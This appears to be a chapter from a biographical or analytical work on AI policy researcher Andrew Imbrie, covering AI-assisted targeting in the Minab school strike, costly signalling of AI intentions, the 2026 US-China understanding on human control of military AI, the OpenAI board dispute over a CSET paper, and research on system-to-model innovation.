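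The war also tested whether a democracy could use such a system responsibly. On 28 February, the war's opening day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI. Earlier reports had blamed outdated targeting data, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) added that the military had ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

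The press findings and Palantir's denial could both be true, because software can work as designed on old data while the people using it check too little. Newsweek reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds. Planners may have prepared many of those targets in advance, so the pace alone does not show how long anyone spent on each. One terrible error also cannot show whether Maven makes more mistakes than human analysts would without it. The Pentagon would have to publish error rates for comparable strikes to show that, and by late November it had not even released its review of this one.

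If the officials' account is right, Minab supports the book's warning about misplaced trust. Petrov doubted his computer and had a few minutes to ask other stations. It is much harder to check a thousand targets in a day, even if a person formally approves each one.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, later tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Soviet Union had also responded to trouble with automation by automating more, but its Dead Hand system took senior people out of the decision, whereas an AI check on old intelligence might catch an error like this one.

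The aftermath only partly supports Imbrie's view that democracies correct their mistakes. Journalists uncovered much of what happened and commanders changed their procedures, but as of September the US military had not officially accepted responsibility. Hudson complained that no rule required the Pentagon, after such serious harm to civilians, to pause, submit to an independent audit or account publicly for its actions.

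## Costly signals and later work at Georgetown, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders have few ways to tell whether a government that promises to use military AI carefully is sincere. Imbrie took up this problem in 2023, after he returned to Georgetown from the UN mission. *Decoding Intentions*, which CSET published that October, examines how governments and companies can show what they intend to do with AI, and how others can judge whether to believe them. Imbrie was the lead author and wrote it with Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who both worked at CSET. Toner also sat on the board of OpenAI.

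### Why promises about AI are hard to believe

Satellites can count missile silos and spot troops gathering at a border, but they can't show whether a drone's software waits for human approval before firing. An engineer could also change that software overnight, and the same AI model may have civilian and military uses.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also point out that private firms lead much of the innovation in AI and may not want what their governments want. A president's promise may therefore be weak evidence of what companies will build, and a foreign government may mistake a company's product for state policy. Patell and Guest, two AI policy researchers, give an example in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the abilities of DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, to American state power. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company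 but is based in London.

A costly signal is a statement or action that would hurt its sender politically, reputationally or financially if they failed to follow through. The idea comes from research on international crises. A standard example is mobilising troops, which is expensive, so a government that does it is probably more serious than one that only issues a warning.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

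*Decoding Intentions* describes four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later behaviour changes it. Patell and Guest trace this classification to a 2021 paper by Quek.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later behaviour change the price? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Yes | A public pledge to test and evaluate AI models |
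| Sunk costs | At the start | No | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | No | Continuing to account for how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, the sender can recover some of it | Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret |

Tying hands harms the sender only if it breaks its word. For example, a leader who announces a policy to voters, or votes for it in an international body, risks embarrassment by going back on it. The signal works if someone would notice the breach and care.

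Sunk costs, by contrast, give a government no new reason to behave well. Once it has built a testing centre, the money is gone whether or not it goes on to test its weapons properly. The centre is still evidence of an interest in safety, because a government without one would probably have spent the money on something else. Imbrie and his co-authors also count licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms as sunk costs, which is an awkward fit because companies would bear much of the cost of the government's signal.

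Installment costs give observers repeated chances to check whether a country is keeping its commitment. If a country regularly accounts for its AI chips and then stops, the change is a warning. The authors acknowledge, however, that such openness can conflict with privacy and security. For example, an inspector who learns enough about a weapon to confirm that it is under human control may also learn how to defeat it.

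Building interpretable models, whose workings people can examine, is an example of a reducible cost. These models may take longer to develop, but the developer can recover some of the expense by finding faults sooner or attracting cautious customers. The easier it is to recover the money, the weaker the signal, because a company that cared only about profit would make the same investment.

The usual short definition of a costly signal, a penalty for backing down, describes only tying hands. A sender that uses sunk costs bears them even if it keeps its word.

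### When the price is too low

A promise binds a government only if the government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. A cautious rival will want this to be true even of the most aggressive government it thinks it might be dealing with. Otherwise such a government could make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it.

Patell and Guest apply this to an extreme case, in which the United States develops AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. They identify two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that AI makes *G* so large that ordinary reputational damage no longer matters much. Other countries might also lose the means to punish a broken promise. The second, the type shift problem, is that officials who are sincere today may change their minds or leave office, and a signal about their intentions reveals little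 about their successors'.

They still think reassurance could work if rivals are unsure whether such a powerful advantage is possible, or whether the United States will get it or would use it against them. A signal then only has to reduce a rival's fear, which is much easier than removing it. Most of the commitments in *Decoding Intentions* also concern more ordinary systems, where *G* is smaller.

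In December 2023, Daniels and Imbrie published an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on how clear signals can help governments avoid miscalculating over AI. It discussed President Biden's new executive order on AI, according to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023). President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after it was issued, on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order became an example of the type shift problem, because it may have been good evidence of what Biden's administration wanted but was poor evidence of what the United States would do under the next president.

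### Military AI and the political declaration

The first of three case studies in *Decoding Intentions* covers military AI and autonomous weapons. The clearest American signal in this area is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in The Hague in February 2023. Its principles include testing systems rigorously, having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

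At first the United States made this declaration alone. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) recommended that Washington work with its closest allies to change that. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) recounts that the State Department released an updated version in November 2023 with new signatories, including Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore and Libya. The declaration had 47 endorsers when Vergun reported on it for the Pentagon's news service in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and the number later passed 50.

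The declaration is an example of tying hands, because more signatories mean a larger audience that might object if the United States ignored its own principles. But it is not a binding treaty and has no inspections or penalties. China and Russia have not endorsed it, so it mostly reassures countries that already had less to fear from American weapons.

A government can also neglect a declaration without openly breaking it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused on the private sector and largely sidestepped norms for military AI, according to an article in Breaking Defense (2025). Such neglect gives other countries no obvious moment to complain, so a government may face almost no penalty for abandoning the declaration.

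### The US-China understanding of November 2026

The framework also helps in judging a more recent promise. Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that, under the agreement, neither country should start a "major military operation" unless a person takes part in the decision.

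This is a weak signal. Bessent's remarks tie American hands a little because they were public, but a treasury secretary's television interview is much easier to disown or reinterpret than a signed text. Nobody has announced spending, inspections or testing to accompany the understanding, so the other three mechanisms are absent.

It is also unclear what would violate the understanding. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then spoke of "major military actions" in the same sentence. The narrower version would leave smaller strikes to machines. "Involved" could describe an officer who studies each target for an hour or one who approves a list of several hundred. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would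 work.

The two governments' earlier agreement on nuclear weapons was more precise because it applied to one kind of weapon and one decision. In November 2024 Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written account of the meeting. American and Chinese security experts have since proposed building on that agreement with nuclear-style safeguards for military AI, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). They worry about cases such as an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, which could leave leaders only minutes to respond.

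The understanding may still be useful, and Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect it. Neither government wants a machine to start a war by accident, and where interests overlap, even statements that commit neither side to anything can help officials decide what to work on next. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends rehearsing crises with competitor nations as well as allies, which could make the understanding more definite. In such an exercise, both sides would have to say, for instance, whether approving a long list of targets counts as human involvement. The two governments could arrange one through the incident channel they announced in September.

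### Democratic AI and the charge of hypocrisy

The second case study covers American efforts to promote "democratic AI", meaning AI designed and used in ways that respect human rights, civil liberties and privacy. *Agile Alliances* had treated such values mainly as a basis for cooperation, but by 2023 Imbrie and his co-authors were more concerned with the costs of proclaiming them.

A speech about democratic values may please European allies but alienate a useful partner that does not share those values. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner call such signals "inadvertently costly" and warn that the United States could also face accusations of hypocrisy. A government that condemns surveillance abroad, for example, invites questions about what its own police and intelligence agencies do.

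An unexpected loss does not necessarily make a signal more believable. If Washington didn't expect to lose a partner over a speech, the loss is weak evidence of how much it valued the principle. Observers have better reason to think Washington is sincere if it then repeats the message, knowing that it could lose partners again.

The charge of hypocrisy is also part of how tying hands is supposed to work. A public commitment binds a government because critics can quote it back. But governments foresee this and may promise less or use wording too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

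### Language models and the dispute at OpenAI

In the third case study, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared how two AI companies had tried to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, which described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Imbrie and his co-authors thought researchers had found it useful but that it had largely failed as a broader signal of commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT's success had pushed competitors to hurry out their own products.

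Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, had delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable one. The authors wrote that this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused. They classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible future revenue it could not expect to recover.

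The comparison led to a dispute because Toner sat on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reprimanded her over the paper. He told colleagues by email that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and he considered the paper dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work. The board, including Toner, had dismissed Altman on 17 November, a few days before the report appeared. He soon returned, and she left the board.

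Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that after the paper came out, Altman lied to other board members to try to push her off the board. She said they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him, so even by her account the paper did not start the crisis. Charles Duhigg had reported in the New Yorker in December 2023 that some directors compared notes and felt Altman had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. Someone familiar with Altman's view told Duhigg that Altman had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate the board.

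Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's later board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the matter. He cited an outside law firm's review, which found that the earlier board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. That finding doesn't really address Toner's complaint, which was about Altman's honesty. According to OpenAI's own summary of the review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, which is consistent with Toner's account but doesn't confirm it.

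Imbrie had no part in the board dispute.

The comparison has held up only in part as an argument about signals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022 and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. He estimated that "probably the world gained a few months", and said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. If so, the sacrifice was large. But Amodei has an obvious interest in this version, and a company may delay a product for several reasons at once. Few outsiders could have known about the decision in 2022, so it could have reassured few people at the time.

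The delay was also a poor guide to Anthropic's later policy. In February 2026 the company dropped a commitment to pause development or delay new models if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it would not help for Anthropic to hold back while rivals kept going. This is another example of the type shift problem. Anthropic's leaders had not changed, but its competitors had become much stronger.

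### From systems back to models

Imbrie's next major CSET study, *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (July 2025), was about how AI advances rather than about intentions. In it, Schiestle and Imbrie argued that policymakers focus too much on the few companies that build the largest models and too little on people who build things around those models.

They distinguish a model from a "compound AI system", which combines at least one model with other components, such as a search tool or a program that rewrites a user's question. A single training process does not produce the whole system. For example, a manufacturer of self-driving cars could build a compound system by training separate networks for cameras, radar and laser sensors and then combining their predictions. Or it could train one model on all the sensor data together.

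In system-to-model innovation, developers learn something from a compound system and build it into a model, which can then do the task without some of the extra parts. One case is AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat a leading Go champion in 2016. It used two neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and the other to estimate who was winning. DeepMind combined both jobs in a single network for AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and became much stronger.

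The path from "chain-of-thought" prompting to reasoning models is a more recent case. Researchers found that language models solved more problems when prompted to work through the steps first. OpenAI later trained its o1 model to reason that way without special prompting.

Schiestle and Imbrie think this pathway opens progress at the frontier to people outside the top laboratories. Their best-known cases are weak support for that, because DeepMind built both versions of AlphaGo and Google researchers did much of the early work on chain-of-thought prompting. The wider community working on prompts is better evidence, since it is large and varied and often finds techniques that improve a model's performance. But a big laboratory can adopt these techniques quickly, and it is still the one with the computing power to train the next model.

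Their advice to governments is to "protect, diffuse, and anticipate":

- Protecting means helping smaller companies whose practical knowledge could lead to future models. Governments might subsidise safety tests and simulated attacks on their systems, and map which firms, researchers and infrastructure matter most in the United States and allied countries.
- To diffuse innovation, the government would give more researchers access to existing models and to the computing power needed to run them. The authors want the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing, to support this as well as training.
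- To anticipate advances, governments would watch which countries are building AI into working systems, since lessons from those systems may appear in the next generation of models. Research agreements with allies could provide early warning.

Protection and diffusion can conflict, because wider access to a technique also makes it easier for a competitor to copy. The paper accepts that AI will spread amid geopolitical rivalry and predicts that countries that make good use of system-level advances will gain economic and military advantages. This adds to *The New Fire*, which put more weight on who controls computing power. A country with fewer chips might still gain an advantage by using other people's models well.

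Schiestle and Imbrie also compare AI to electricity at length, a comparison that Imbrie and Buchanan had found too comforting in 2022. They point out that factories benefited fully from electric power only after managers rearranged their machines around it, and that growing demand from those factories then encouraged improvements in generating and distributing electricity. Their version is less reassuring than the one Imbrie had rejected, because the brief also mentions the social upheaval and safety problems that came with electrification.
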